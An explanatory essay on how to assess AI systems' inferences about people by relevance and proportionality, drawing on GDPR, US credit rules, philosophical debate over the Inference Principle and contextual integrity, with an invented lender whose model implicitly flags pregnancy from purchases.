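# Judging an AI system's use of personal information by relevance and proportionality

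## What it means for an AI system to use information about a person

An AI system uses information about a person when a fact or guess about that person affects what the system does. A bank's scoring model uses a repayment record to decide on a loan, and a shop's recommender uses past purchases to choose offers. Shopkeepers and lenders did the same long before computers, and much of it troubles nobody. The harder cases arise because a modern system can infer a great deal from very little. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) begins with two everyday requests to ChatGPT. The system may be able to estimate a user's income from a question about planning a holiday, or guess at a medical history from a question about medication, even though the user mentioned neither income nor illness.

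An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond anything they stated or anyone recorded about them. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model.) Inference differs from memory. An assistant that stores "I don't eat meat" and brings it up a week later has only kept what the user typed. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, a woman called Alice asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has said nothing about her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager. The chatbot can plausibly conclude something about all three from what it learned in training about workplaces and how people write to their bosses. Because very little of this information is in the email itself, removing the sensitive words protects Alice less than one might expect.

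Contextual integrity and European data protection law both bear on which inferences are acceptable. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of its social setting. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in 2018. Together, the theory and the law require that a use of information be relevant to its setting and proportionate to its aim. Few people object to this requirement, but it is hard to say how someone with access to a real system would check whether the system meets it.

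### Supplied, observed and inferred data

Personal data are usually sorted by origin. Supplied data are what a person gives on purpose, such as an address typed into a form. Observed data are what a service records of the person's behaviour, such as a purchase history. Inferred data are what somebody concludes from either, such as a credit score. The Article 29 Working Party, an independent EU advisory body on data protection, used these categories in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) to settle which data people may take with them when they move to another service. The GDPR grants that right only over data they have "provided", which the Working Party took to include both supplied and observed data. A customer may therefore take her transaction history but not her credit score, because the lender created the score, although she can still ask to see it. The score is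 still personal data on the reading in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which counts an inference about an identifiable person as personal data whether or not the person supplied anything.

Some authors use finer categories. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* classifies purchase history as observed data and a credit risk score as inferred data, but puts credit ratios in a separate class of derived data. Anyone can recalculate a ratio of debts to income, and it can be wrong only if the debts or the income are wrong. A credit score rests on what happened to other people with similar records, so it can be wrong about a person even when every figure behind it is correct.

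In practice, the kinds of information get mixed. A data broker may guess that a household is expecting a baby and sell the guess to a lender, where it will appear in the same files as the date of birth and look just as factual.

These kinds of data also differ in how much control a person has over them. She can withhold supplied data by leaving a form field blank. She can withhold some observed data, with more trouble, by paying in cash. To withhold an inference, she would have to know which of her harmless habits reveal it, and few people do. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, wrote in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), that inferring characteristics people have not actively disclosed undermines their ability to control their own data.

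### Three ways of using an attribute

An attribute is any characteristic of a person, such as age or pregnancy. The simplest way for a system to use an attribute is as an input, a field in the data that goes into the system. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2017), part of the regulation against credit discrimination, allow a statistically sound scoring system to include an applicant's age as a predictor, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Anyone can check whether such a lender uses age by reading the list of inputs.

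A system can also output an attribute, such as a label in a database or a remark, as when a chatbot congratulates a user on a pregnancy after she asked only about folic acid. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that writes such labels from people's chat histories. In their example, the tool takes a request for help with a sick-leave note and produces the label "May feel work pressure while sick", with a confidence of 78%. One system's output easily becomes another's input. The tool adapts an existing design called a general user model, a running file of conclusions about a person that AI assistants draw on in the background. Someone whose assistant works this way may never see the file behind its tailored answers.

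The third way leaves no trace in the list of inputs or in anything the system says. Take a model that a lender trains to predict default, that is, failure to repay. In training, a computer runs through the records of past borrowers and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions fit what those borrowers did. Nobody tells the model who was pregnant. Suppose, though, that borrowers who bought folic acid, maternity clothes and a cot went on to miss slightly more payments than others. The computer can then fit the records better by combining those purchases into one intermediate quantity, *h*, and letting the risk score rise with it. In a toy version:

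*h* = *a*₁ × (folic acid) + *a*₂ × (maternity clothes) + *a*₃ × (cot)

risk score = (part due to income, debts and repayment history) + *b* × *h*

Training sets the numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *b*, and nothing in the program labels *h*. If *h* is high mostly for pregnant applicants, the model represents pregnancy. If *b* is also not zero, that representation affects who gets a loan. A model can also represent an attribute without that representation affecting its output. Real models have far more intermediate quantities, and an attribute may be spread across many of them. A latent feature is an attribute that a model represents although it was neither an input nor a training target. To look for one, researchers train a probe, a small second model, to predict the attribute from the first model's internal state.

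Banning one of these uses does not prevent the others. Deleting the question "Are you pregnant?" from the application form does not change *h*. A chatbot forbidden to mention pregnancy can still choose its answers as if the user were pregnant. Proxy use means that the model's output depends on a stand-in such as the cot, which can also be present in the data without affecting the output.

### What would make a test operational

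Information is relevant if it bears on the question that the decision has to answer. Using it is proportionate if the aim is worth the burden on the person and no less intrusive means would work about as well. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a customer who has her bank transactions sent to a service that helps her manage her budget. The service does not need to accept every transaction, or to keep the details of each payment after labelling it. Once it has labelled a payment "health", it does not need the name of the clinic to help with her budget.

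Relevance is easy to judge in the budgeting case, where nobody is predicting anything. It is harder to judge when information is used for prediction. On a weak reading, information is relevant if it improves the prediction at all. With enough records, almost any information does so at least slightly. Even the hour at which someone applies for a loan may well help a lender predict repayment. On a strong reading, the information must also be of a kind that belongs in this sort of decision, whatever it predicts. Which kinds belong cannot be determined statistically, so the standard has to come from the norms of lending or from law.

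Legal texts often leave the standard open. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, warn newcomers that the GDPR is vague in places and "speaks at the level of aspirational principle". They add that talking to the regulator is a routine part of compliance in Europe, whereas American firms usually expect a penalty when a regulator contacts them. Vague principles may work tolerably well when a company has months to discuss them with a regulator, but they are less useful to an engineer who has to decide the same day whether to include a column of data in a model.

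An operational test would help that engineer. Such a test specifies in advance the procedure and what the assessor needs (which records, what access to the model). Two competent assessors who apply it separately reach the same verdict, and some possible finding would show that verdict to be wrong. The instruction "Use only appropriate data" meets none of these requirements.

The American rule against counting age against elderly credit applicants comes close to giving assessors a clear test, at least when the lender uses an old-fashioned scorecard, a printed table that awards points for each answer on the form. Two assessors who look up the points for elderly applicants will read the same number, and if it is a penalty, anyone who had declared the lender compliant must back down. The rule is harder to apply to a learned model. Age may raise an applicant's score at one income and lower it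 at another, so the assessors would first have to agree on what counting age against somebody means.

A test can be operational and still be bad. The rule "admit any data that catch more defaulters" has clear inputs, a procedure and a repeatable verdict that a recount could overturn, but it would allow the use of medical records. Two assessors may also reach the same verdict because they share a mistake. Someone still has to argue, on moral or legal grounds, that the test measures what matters.

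### An invented lender

This example and its figures are invented, and it is small enough to run each test by hand. A lender receives 10,000 applications for consumer loans. If it granted them all, 500 borrowers would default. It scores every applicant with a model and refuses the riskiest 1,000. The basic model uses income, debts and repayment history. The full model adds the applicants' card purchases. A reduced model uses the same data as the full model, except purchases from pharmacies and purchases of baby goods.

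| | Basic model | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused who would default | 300 | 315 | 312 |
| Refused who would have repaid | 700 | 685 | 688 |
| Refused among the 400 whom the full model flags as pregnant | 40 | 100 | not specified |
| Would default, among those flagged and refused | 10 | 15 | not specified |

The full model in effect flags 400 applicants as pregnant from their pharmacy and baby-goods purchases, as a high *h* would, although nobody requested a pregnancy prediction and the model outputs no such label. Of the 200 applicants who are pregnant, it flags 120 (60%) and misses 80. The other 280 people it flags are not pregnant and may have been shopping for someone else, such as a sister.

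In the flagged group, 24 people (6%) would default, compared with 5% of all applicants. Yet the lender refuses 10% of the group under the basic model and 25% under the full one. The lender always refuses exactly 1,000 applicants, so the 60 extra refusals in this group mean 60 fewer among the other 9,600.

This case is easier to assess than a real one would be. A real lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate figures that the table gives. It also would not normally know which applicants are pregnant. To check the flag, it would have to ask them, and so collect the fact at issue.

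EU law sets a similar rule for real lenders. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires them to judge applicants on "relevant and accurate" information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The information must be "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit", so a small, short loan justifies less investigation than a large, long one. Lenders may not use social networks as a source, or use special category data, the GDPR's term for data revealing health, beliefs, ethnic origin and similar matters. The European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Consumer credits* (2023), says it applies from 20 November 2026. Spain had not adopted its reform by that date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

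The American rules come closer still to the invented case. The 2017 text from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forbids lenders to "make assumptions or use aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have children, or to lose income for that reason. This clearly applies to a loan officer who assumes that a newly married applicant will have children and quit work. It is less clear whether it applies to the number *b*, because an applicant's lawyer would call *b* a statistic about what happened to earlier parents, while the lender's lawyer would call it a statistic about shopping.

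That dispute now matters more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, takes the position that the Act does not allow claims against a neutral policy merely because it disadvantages a protected group more than others. Under that reading, an objector could not rely on the jump from 40 refusals to 100 alone and would have to show something about what the model uses. The European ban on special category data raises a similar difficulty, because no document in the lender's file mentions a pregnancy, though the file includes a card statement that lists a pharmacy.

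## Whether drawing a conclusion can itself wrong a person

Suppose the invented lender obtained the applicant's card statement, which lists a pharmacy, fairly and with her agreement. Its model flags her as pregnant, but this doesn't affect her loan. If she still has a valid complaint, an assessor must examine what the system infers as well as what the lender does with the result. The assessor can judge the later use alone if drawing a conclusion from fairly obtained information can never wrong anyone.

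### The Inference Principle

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, the philosopher Jakob Mainz (2022) argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. This Inference Principle leaves open whether an inference could wrong someone in another way. The right is a moral one, so a lender might hold data lawfully and still not have obtained them legitimately in this sense.

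In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom knows from a textbook what dialysis is for and concludes that Smith's kidneys are failing, a fact Smith did not realise he was giving away. In another, Jones bores his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of that type of truck very often vote Republican, and has the computer work out that Jones very probably does too. Jones would have preferred to keep his politics to himself. Applied to Tim, the argument runs as follows:

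1. Tim obtained his information legitimately. Jones told him about the truck on purpose, and the data on voters were public.
2. Moving from that information to a conclusion about Jones is an unobjectionable step.
3. Whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable.
4. Merely knowing something about a person cannot violate that person's right to privacy, so any violation must lie in how the knowledge came about.
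5. Tim has therefore not violated Jones's right to privacy.

The idea that unobjectionable steps lead to unobjectionable results comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from another just distribution. The claim that merely knowing something about a person cannot violate his privacy comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that looking at him or listening to him can violate it.

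The premise that inferring is an unobjectionable step needs the most support, because a critic will deny it. Mainz defends it mainly by arguing that otherwise a mere thought could violate somebody's rights. On this view, someone with racist thoughts violates no rights until the thoughts lead to discriminatory conduct. This is persuasive about Tom, who infers in his head, but it gives little support in Tim's case. Mainz notes that the model does the inferring for Tim, who only reads the output and forms a belief, and thinks it would be strange to accuse him of a violation. But Tim trains the model and runs it on a neighbour, which is conduct, and conduct can violate rights even if thoughts cannot.

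Mainz also mentions an objection by Lauritz Munch, who sees no privacy difference between learning a fact by statistical inference and learning it with an X-ray device. Few people would defend a lender that secretly scanned its applicants for pregnancies. Mainz suggests that the Inference Principle explains why people object to the scan but not to the statistical inference, and leaves a full reply for another occasion. This explanation will satisfy only people who already think that running the statistical model is innocent.

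The principle also covers fewer commercial systems than one might expect. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis to learn about the kidneys, knowing that Smith would miss the connection and would not want him to know. Mainz accepts that Tom would then have obtained the information by deception, and so illegitimately. A company that offers a free quiz to estimate its users' health is acting much like Tom in this version of the case. The invented lender did not set out to detect pregnancies, but it could hardly claim innocence once an engineer had noticed that the purchases revealed them.

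Mainz also assumes that the inference is correct. The hypothetical lender could correctly conclude that a flagged applicant has a 30% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2% for applicants in general. If it records every flagged applicant as "pregnant", it is wrong about 280 of them. Mainz doubts that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy but does not argue for this, so the defence of the principle does not cover those 280 records.

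### What a person gives up by making something public

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) reject the principle. They begin with Samaritans Radar, an app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity reasoned that public tweets raise no privacy issue. After an outcry, it permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

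Rumbold and Wilson think the charity misunderstood what people give up by tweeting. Waiving a right means releasing others from the duties that go with it, and nobody can do that by accident, just as a driver who leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away. A person who publishes one fact therefore keeps her right over other facts that can be inferred from it, unless she meant to publish those as well. Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to support medical research, not knowing that an expert could use it to diagnose her with a rare disorder. Brian, a researcher, makes the diagnosis and takes it to the newspapers. They conclude that he violates her right to privacy.

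People can accidentally make a duty impossible to fulfil. When a couple quarrel loudly with the windows open, their neighbour cannot help hearing that they are quarrelling, so he has no duty not to hear it. He can still avoid listening for the details or repeating them, and Rumbold and Wilson think he should.

The story of Annabel does not show that inference alone can wrong someone, because Brian also publicises her condition. Someone who thinks inferring is harmless can condemn him just as strongly for publicising it. Rumbold and Wilson also consider a case without the publicity, in which Annabel chats at a party with Sherlock Holmes and he works out her disorder from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right merely by trying to work it out. They admit that this is surprising, and they limit the duty not to infer. It lapses when someone cannot help drawing the conclusion,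 as when one taste of a friend's coq au vin shows that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. It also applies only where there is reason to think that the person wanted the fact kept private. And an infringement may be justified overall, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

One proposed rule is that data analysts should neither appropriate nor disclose information they have reason to think its subject wished to keep private. The rule permits detecting flu from tweets, since flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms seem relaxed about them. It forbids detecting suicidal thoughts, and it would probably also forbid a lender from flagging applicants as pregnant, because an applicant has an obvious reason not to want a lender to know.

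Mainz replies that people can waive rights without meaning to. If consent is an act of communication, a person may communicate more than she intended, and others may rely on what she communicated. Mainz also considers a case in which Tim already knows how truck owners vote, and knows he won't be able to resist inferring how Jones votes once he learns what Jones drives. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would have to look away when Jones comes home and cover his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him. Rumbold and Wilson cannot answer that Tim's duty lapses because he can't resist the inference, since he can avoid it by not looking.

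This is a good objection to a duty between neighbours, but it is much weaker against a similar duty on a lender. A lender can look away by leaving pharmacy and baby-goods purchases out of its data, as the invented lender does in its reduced model, and it isn't absurd to ask an engineer to do that.

Inferences can also concern people who supplied nothing. Mainz discusses the complaint that Facebook can infer a non-user's politics from what friends post, and answers that everyone makes such guesses about friends of friends. Mainz adds that if Facebook did wrong, it may have done so earlier, by collecting people's contact details from their friends' phones. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, call it a "privacy dependency" when what one person shares reveals something about another. In the invented case, for example, a woman who buys a cot for her sister may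 reveal the sister's pregnancy to the bank. On Rumbold and Wilson's account, the sister has waived nothing, because she has published nothing. Mainz would ask only whether the bank obtained the purchase record legitimately.

### The priest and his first confessor

An anecdote in Ruth Gavison's *Privacy and the limits of law* (1980) raises a difficulty for both accounts. A priest at a party remarks, without giving a name, that the first person who ever confessed to him confessed to a murder. Another guest then arrives and tells the company that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Everyone present can now work out that the guest confessed to a murder, although neither man has said so.

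On Mainz's principle, whether the guests may draw the inference depends on whether the priest was entitled to tell his anonymous story. If he was, they obtained both statements legitimately and may put them together. If he betrayed a confidence by telling it, they obtained one statement illegitimately and the principle no longer protects the inference. But the remark seemed harmless until the newcomer spoke, so nobody could have judged it properly without asking what someone else might add. A data broker's anonymous records similarly become revealing when a second file supplies the names. An assessor who checked the legitimacy of each file separately could approve both and miss what they reveal together.

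On Rumbold and Wilson's account, the newcomer keeps his right to privacy about the murder because he chose to reveal only that he was the first to confess. The guests cannot help drawing the conclusion, but they can choose whether to spread it. They may still be justified in calling the police, which makes murder an awkward example for weighing ordinary secrets. Both accounts can therefore support the view that the guests do not wrong him by drawing the conclusion. Rumbold and Wilson's account supports it only because the inference was unavoidable, though, and that excuse would not be available to somebody who wrote a program to match anonymous confessions with names.

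### Beliefs that wrong people

The flagged applicant might also complain about something other than privacy. A standard example in philosophy concerns a Black member of a club whom another guest silently takes for a waiter, because most of the Black people in the building are staff. The guest may have the odds right and may never act on the belief, and yet many people think that the guest has wronged the member. This is doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. *If beliefs can wrong, when do they do so?* quotes a definition by Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder: it happens when

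 "one person wrongs another in virtue of what she believes about him".

In *Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Basu points to ordinary practices in which many people treat beliefs as wrongs. Christians confess to sinning in thought as well as in word and deed, and people feel entitled to an apology when someone they love believes the worst of them. These practices are some evidence that beliefs can wrong people. That view is consistent with the Inference Principle, which concerns only privacy rights. The lender might respect the applicant's privacy and still wrong her by regarding her as a bad risk because she is pregnant.

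The usual objection is that people do not control their beliefs. Nobody standing in the rain can decide to believe that it is dry. If people can wrong others only by what they could have avoided, and they cannot avoid their beliefs, then no belief wrongs anyone. Mainz accepts a modest version of the premise about control, that people sometimes cannot form or resist a belief at will. But people have some control over which evidence they look for. Mainz reports that Munch describes "indirect" duties to act in ways that keep one from forming a particular belief.

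This objection is weak when a system was designed to form and store conclusions. Monteiro and colleagues designed their tool to label people. They could have excluded health labels, required more confidence before the tool wrote a label, or deleted each label after use. The objection still has some force for a latent feature such as *h*, which may be unknown to everyone. But once a probe has found the feature, leaving the model unchanged is a choice.

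An inference that a company could have avoided did not necessarily wrong anyone. Basu and Schroeder's definition of doxastic wronging requires a believer, and a database may not believe anything. In a summary of work on this question, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that predictions from COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, may involve doxastic wronging or something analogous to it, in addition to any unjust sentences that follow. The analogy is fairly close when staff treat a stored label as something the company knows about a customer, but strained when the label is a number that nobody reads.

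### What the assessor has to test

An assessor who agrees with Mainz would ask how the lender obtained the card records, whether it misled anyone to get them, and what it does with the flag. Mainz accepts that a company can use an inference wrongly, for instance to manipulate voters, but also holds that someone who waives her right over a piece of information waives it over whatever follows from that information. Taken literally, this would let the lender publish a list of its pregnant applicants without violating their privacy, provided they had waived their rights over information about their purchases. An assessor can think that drawing the inference wrongs no one without accepting this view of waivers, and can assess disclosure separately.

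Rumbold and Wilson's rule requires a test at the moment of inference. For each label the system can generate, the assessor would ask whether the developers had reason to think people would want that fact kept private. Disclosing the fact needs a separate test, even when the inference was unavoidable. An assessor persuaded by Basu would also consider what a label implies about a person, no matter how accurate it is or how few people see it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, also argues that inferences from legitimately held data can harm privacy, but she appeals to the norms that govern the inferred fact.

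When a system is designed to infer personal attributes, the case for testing the inference itself is stronger than the case for exempting it. A company that pays engineers to label its customers doesn't fit either reason for the exemption, which are that thoughts violate no rights and that people don't choose their beliefs. Even an assessor who agrees with Mainz might want the test as a precaution, since a company cannot leak or sell a label it never made. A latent feature needs different treatment because no one decided to infer anything. The assessor has to find out whether the model represents the attribute at all, and whether its decisions depend on it.

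## Testing an inference against the norms of its setting

Contextual integrity starts from the setting, whereas Rumbold and Wilson would have an assessor ask what a person wanted to keep private. Tenants show a landlord their payslips but would be startled if a colleague asked to see them. Citizens expect to learn how their representatives voted but expect their own votes to stay secret. Nissenbaum takes such expectations as signs that social life divides into settings, such as health care, education and finance. Each setting has its own roles, purposes and information norms, which are rules about who may pass what kind of information about whom to whom, and on what condition. Many of these norms are not written into any statute or contract, and people notice them mainly when somebody breaks one.

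A patient who describes intimate symptoms to a doctor has not traded away any privacy in return for treatment, because the norms of health care call for her to do so. (For the same reason the theory contains no general preference for collecting less, which puts it at odds with data minimisation.)

### Five values and three steps

The assessor begins by describing the flow of information with five values:

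1. The subject is the person whom the information concerns.
2. The sender passes it on.
3. The recipient gets it.
4. The information type is its topic, such as a salary or a diagnosis.
5. The transmission principle is the condition on which it passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal duty.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these values, and it often explains a complaint that the others leave unexplained. With a street camera, for example, the flow of information is no longer reciprocal, because people cannot see who is watching through it, whereas they can look back at a passer-by. This is a reply to defenders of street cameras, who say that any passer-by can see people in a street anyway. Nissenbaum asks for all five values because people will fill in a missing one in different ways. The values also have to name roles, such as "doctor" rather than "person A",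 since a doctor has training and duties that person A may lack.

In the second step, the assessor compares the flow with the settled, or in Nissenbaum's term "entrenched", norm. If a priest repeats a confession to a third party, the information reaches the wrong recipient, so the flow is a *prima facie* violation, meaning a violation unless something justifies it. Many new flows are justified, and rejecting them all would only protect existing habits.

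In the third step, the assessor therefore judges the departure by asking who gains and who loses, how the flow affects ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum says other privacy debates leave out these purposes. Suppose employers want to see medical records to hire the healthiest candidates. Employers would gain and patients would lose, and people could argue about those interests indefinitely. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's, so the flow would defeat the purpose of health care. The same reasoning can justify a flow that the patient doesn't want, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to public health officials.

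### Norms for derived data

Nissenbaum compares inference to a food chain, in which higher-order data feed on lower-order data. The guests at the priest's party moved up this chain when they combined two remarks. American officials in the 1980s could do the same by matching a list of welfare recipients against a list of federal employees to find people who were claiming welfare while earning a government salary.

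Companies commonly assume that the norms for raw data also apply to facts derived from it. Nissenbaum traces this assumption to a wider commercial logic in which customers hand over data in exchange for services, companies may trade that data like other property, and a company that infers something from data it legitimately holds has not compromised anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum rejects this last claim, which is close to Mainz's Inference Principle. The best-known case against it concerns the American retailer Target.

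Target analysed its customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Nissenbaum thinks the case was shocking partly because the purchases seemed to have nothing to do with pregnancy, and partly because an ordinary department store could uncover something so personal. A customer may accept that Target knows what she bought and still be uneasy that it knows she is pregnant. Of the five values, the subject and the recipient are the same for both facts, but her unease makes sense because the information type has changed from purchases to pregnancy. The transmission principle has changed too, since she revealed the purchases by shopping there but never told the shop about the pregnancy. If the norm is that a shop learns of a pregnancy only when the customer mentions it, inferring the pregnancy still violates that norm. Nissenbaum makes the same argument about Facebook and sexual orientation.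 If the norm is that the company knows only what users post, it still applies when the company can infer their orientation from their friendships.

Nissenbaum finds it at least as plausible as the companies' view that the norms apply in the other direction, so that purchases of vitamins and toiletries become as confidential as pregnancy. Similarly, Americans came to support tighter limits on the use of Social Security numbers once they saw how the numbers enabled fraud, and on the use of telephone metadata after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. Nissenbaum also points to ammonium nitrate fertiliser, an ingredient of several terrorist bombs. Nobody would defend making a bomb on the ground that its ingredients are harmless, and in 2011 the American government proposed that buyers of large amounts of the fertiliser should register.

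Her own position is that norms do not automatically carry over from source data to what is inferred from it, or from the inference back to the data. However good the statistics behind an inference, the assessor has to evaluate separately whether anyone may have the result, and may then have reason to restrict the source data too. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that the theory leaves out inferred information, such as an age estimated from a photograph. Settings have norms about who may know a person's age, including an estimated one.

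The marketing label "rural everlasting" is harder to handle. Data brokers, which trade in personal data, use it for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. A doctor who infers heart disease from blood pressure and smoking is inferring a condition that already had a name and that other tests might confirm. Brokers invented the "rural everlasting" category, so no setting has a norm about who may know that a person belongs to it. Nissenbaum nevertheless advises against drawing a sharp line between the two inferences. Both are used to classify people in order to treat them differently, whether by charging heart patients higher insurance premiums or by giving the "rural everlasting" worse offers or prices. Medicine also has constructed categories, such as irritable bowel syndrome, which began as a name for symptoms that tend to occur together.

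An assessor cannot reach a verdict at the second step when there is no norm to compare with. Nissenbaum originally presented the third step as a comparison between an old practice and a new one, but by 2019 she had concluded that it doesn't require an old practice. For "rural everlasting", the assessor would go straight to asking who gets the worse offers and whether they deserve them.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that many claims about what AI can infer rest on careless methods. They are replying to some privacy scholars who doubt that it is still useful to distinguish types of information. These scholars reason that if AI can infer everything from everything, electricity readings reveal health as surely as a medical file does, and there is little point in calling only the file sensitive. But a typical model of political orientation is trained on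 users who happened to state theirs, finds whatever else their profiles have in common, and then labels everybody else. Nobody has to specify what political orientation is or why those data should bear on it, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting".

The reply is effective against the word "everything". It is weaker for inferences about pregnancy, which has a clear definition and an obvious connection with buying a cot. A bad inference also does at least as much damage as a good one to a person who is refused a loan because of it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that regulation cannot rely on information type alone, and they want it to consider the actors and the purposes of use too.

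### A sixth value for use

None of the five values directly records what the recipient does with the information. Suppose the invented lender asks for a card statement, the applicant agrees, and the lender uses it to check for fraud and later to score her. The five values may be identical for both, yet most people would want to distinguish the two uses.

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a value for how information is used. American privacy rules for health and financial data often refer to use. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded, citing company takeovers. The rules may forbid a fitness app to pass its records to an insurer, but an insurer that buys the company gets them anyway. Inference strengthens the case, because a lender that works out on its own computers that someone is pregnant has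 not passed anything to anyone.

An assessor can also record use as part of the transmission principle. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025), which applies the theory to national statistical offices, lists permitted uses among the conditions of a flow, but objects that too much of the theory's power depends on how someone fills in that one value. In *CA-CI*, Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) make purpose a separate value. A separate entry is safer for an assessor because a blank space on a form is easier to notice than a use missing from a long list of conditions. It also fits how people judge, since most participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues referred to whether a use matched their reason for sharing the text.

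### Signals that mean nothing yet

Nissenbaum admits a more serious gap in contextual integrity. Taken literally, it cannot classify the flow of what she calls data primitives as respecting or violating privacy. These are raw signals such as the electrical pulse from a mouse, the readings of motion sensors, and bare GPS coordinates. Software interprets the pulse as a click, then as a click on a particular page, and finally as an order for shoes or a search for syphilis. Most people have firm views about who may know of the search but none about the pulse, because social norms regulate what people understand, and the pulse does not yet mean anything to them.

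When engineers try to build privacy into a product, nobody may know what a later model will be able to extract from its data. Nissenbaum gives the example of a manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls for large buildings, which insisted that there was no privacy to design in because its sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those readings can show where people are in a building, and a list of office numbers may be enough to identify them. In another of her examples, a model predicts a personality disorder from smartphone signals, such as the phone's movements and how quickly its owner responds to messages.

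Nissenbaum answers that rival theories only postpone the problem. A theory that makes consent decisive can be applied to any signal, but a person who agrees to share gyroscope readings has no idea what she is agreeing to reveal. This criticism of consent is fair, but it does not supply a test. Nissenbaum says she has no clear set of recommendations, but she proposes that companies let others inspect how they get from raw signals to meaningful facts, and that they bear the burden of showing that the results harm no one, including people a model misclassifies.

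An assessor can make some use of this by not treating the absence of a norm as enough reason to approve a signal, and by asking what the company infers from that signal. The card purchases in the hypothetical lender example are not data primitives, because anyone can understand what a pharmacy sells. If the lender also recorded how fast applicants type, the assessor would have nothing to compare with a norm until a model linked typing speed to, say, a tremor.

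### The invented lender in three steps

The lender's case contains two flows, which the assessor should describe separately.

| | Card purchases | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | The applicant, or someone she shops for |
| Sender | Her card company | Nobody; the model derives it |
| Recipient | The lender | The lender |
| Information type | Purchases | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | With her agreement | Without her knowledge |

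The purchases may pass the second step if lenders in that market customarily ask for statements and applicants understand why. The pregnancy does not pass, because lenders normally learn of one only if the applicant chooses to mention it, perhaps to explain a coming drop in income. The law is some evidence of this norm. The European directive on consumer credit directs lenders to economic circumstances, and the American rules forbid assumptions about who will have children. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a similar case, in which a woman gives her name and address for a loan and a system then infers her sex. It argues that the norms under which she gave the lender her name did not include using it to classify her by sex.

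Two careful assessors could disagree about the information type. One writes "pregnancy", because the flag picks out 120 of the 200 pregnant applicants. The other writes "credit risk", because the model outputs only a risk score and nobody at the lender has seen a pregnancy label. Lenders have always estimated credit risk, so on the second description nothing departs from the norm. Nissenbaum's remarks on "rural everlasting" partly favour the first assessor, but she also notes that a company can sort people for different treatment without forming any concept of what they have in common, a case she leaves to others. The quantity *h* in the lender's model is such a case until somebody examines it.

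A third possible entry is "shopping habits". Nissenbaum mentions a much-cited correlation between creditworthiness and buying premium birdseed. An assessor who objects to the lender's use of birdseed purchases is objecting to any use of shopping habits in lending. One who objects only to the use of the cot and folic acid purchases, because of what they reveal, would ask the lender to make different changes.

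*SkillPrivus* (2026), an audit of the add-on skills that AI agents use, marks a case "incomplete" when the evidence does not settle a value, rather than presuming the flow appropriate. It also does not treat every derived attribute as a violation, but takes into account the stated purpose and the conventions of the domain. Applied to the lender, the "incomplete" rule would mean withholding approval until someone had tested what *h* represents. Two assessors following it would at least agree that they did not yet have a verdict.

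Suppose they agree that the type of information is pregnancy and that the flow departs from the norm. For the third step, they can calculate who gains and who loses. Under the basic model, the lender refuses 30 flagged applicants who would have repaid. Under the full model it refuses 85, an increase of 55. Among everyone else, these wrongful refusals fall from 670 to 600, a decrease of 70. The lender also avoids 15 more defaults. The total is a small net gain, but an assessor may also care how the losses are distributed, and they all fall on the 400 flagged applicants, most of whom are not pregnant.

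They may also disagree about values. Fairness to pregnant women counts against the full model, but the 70 other applicants who now get loans can also appeal to fairness, because the lender would have wrongly refused them under the basic model.

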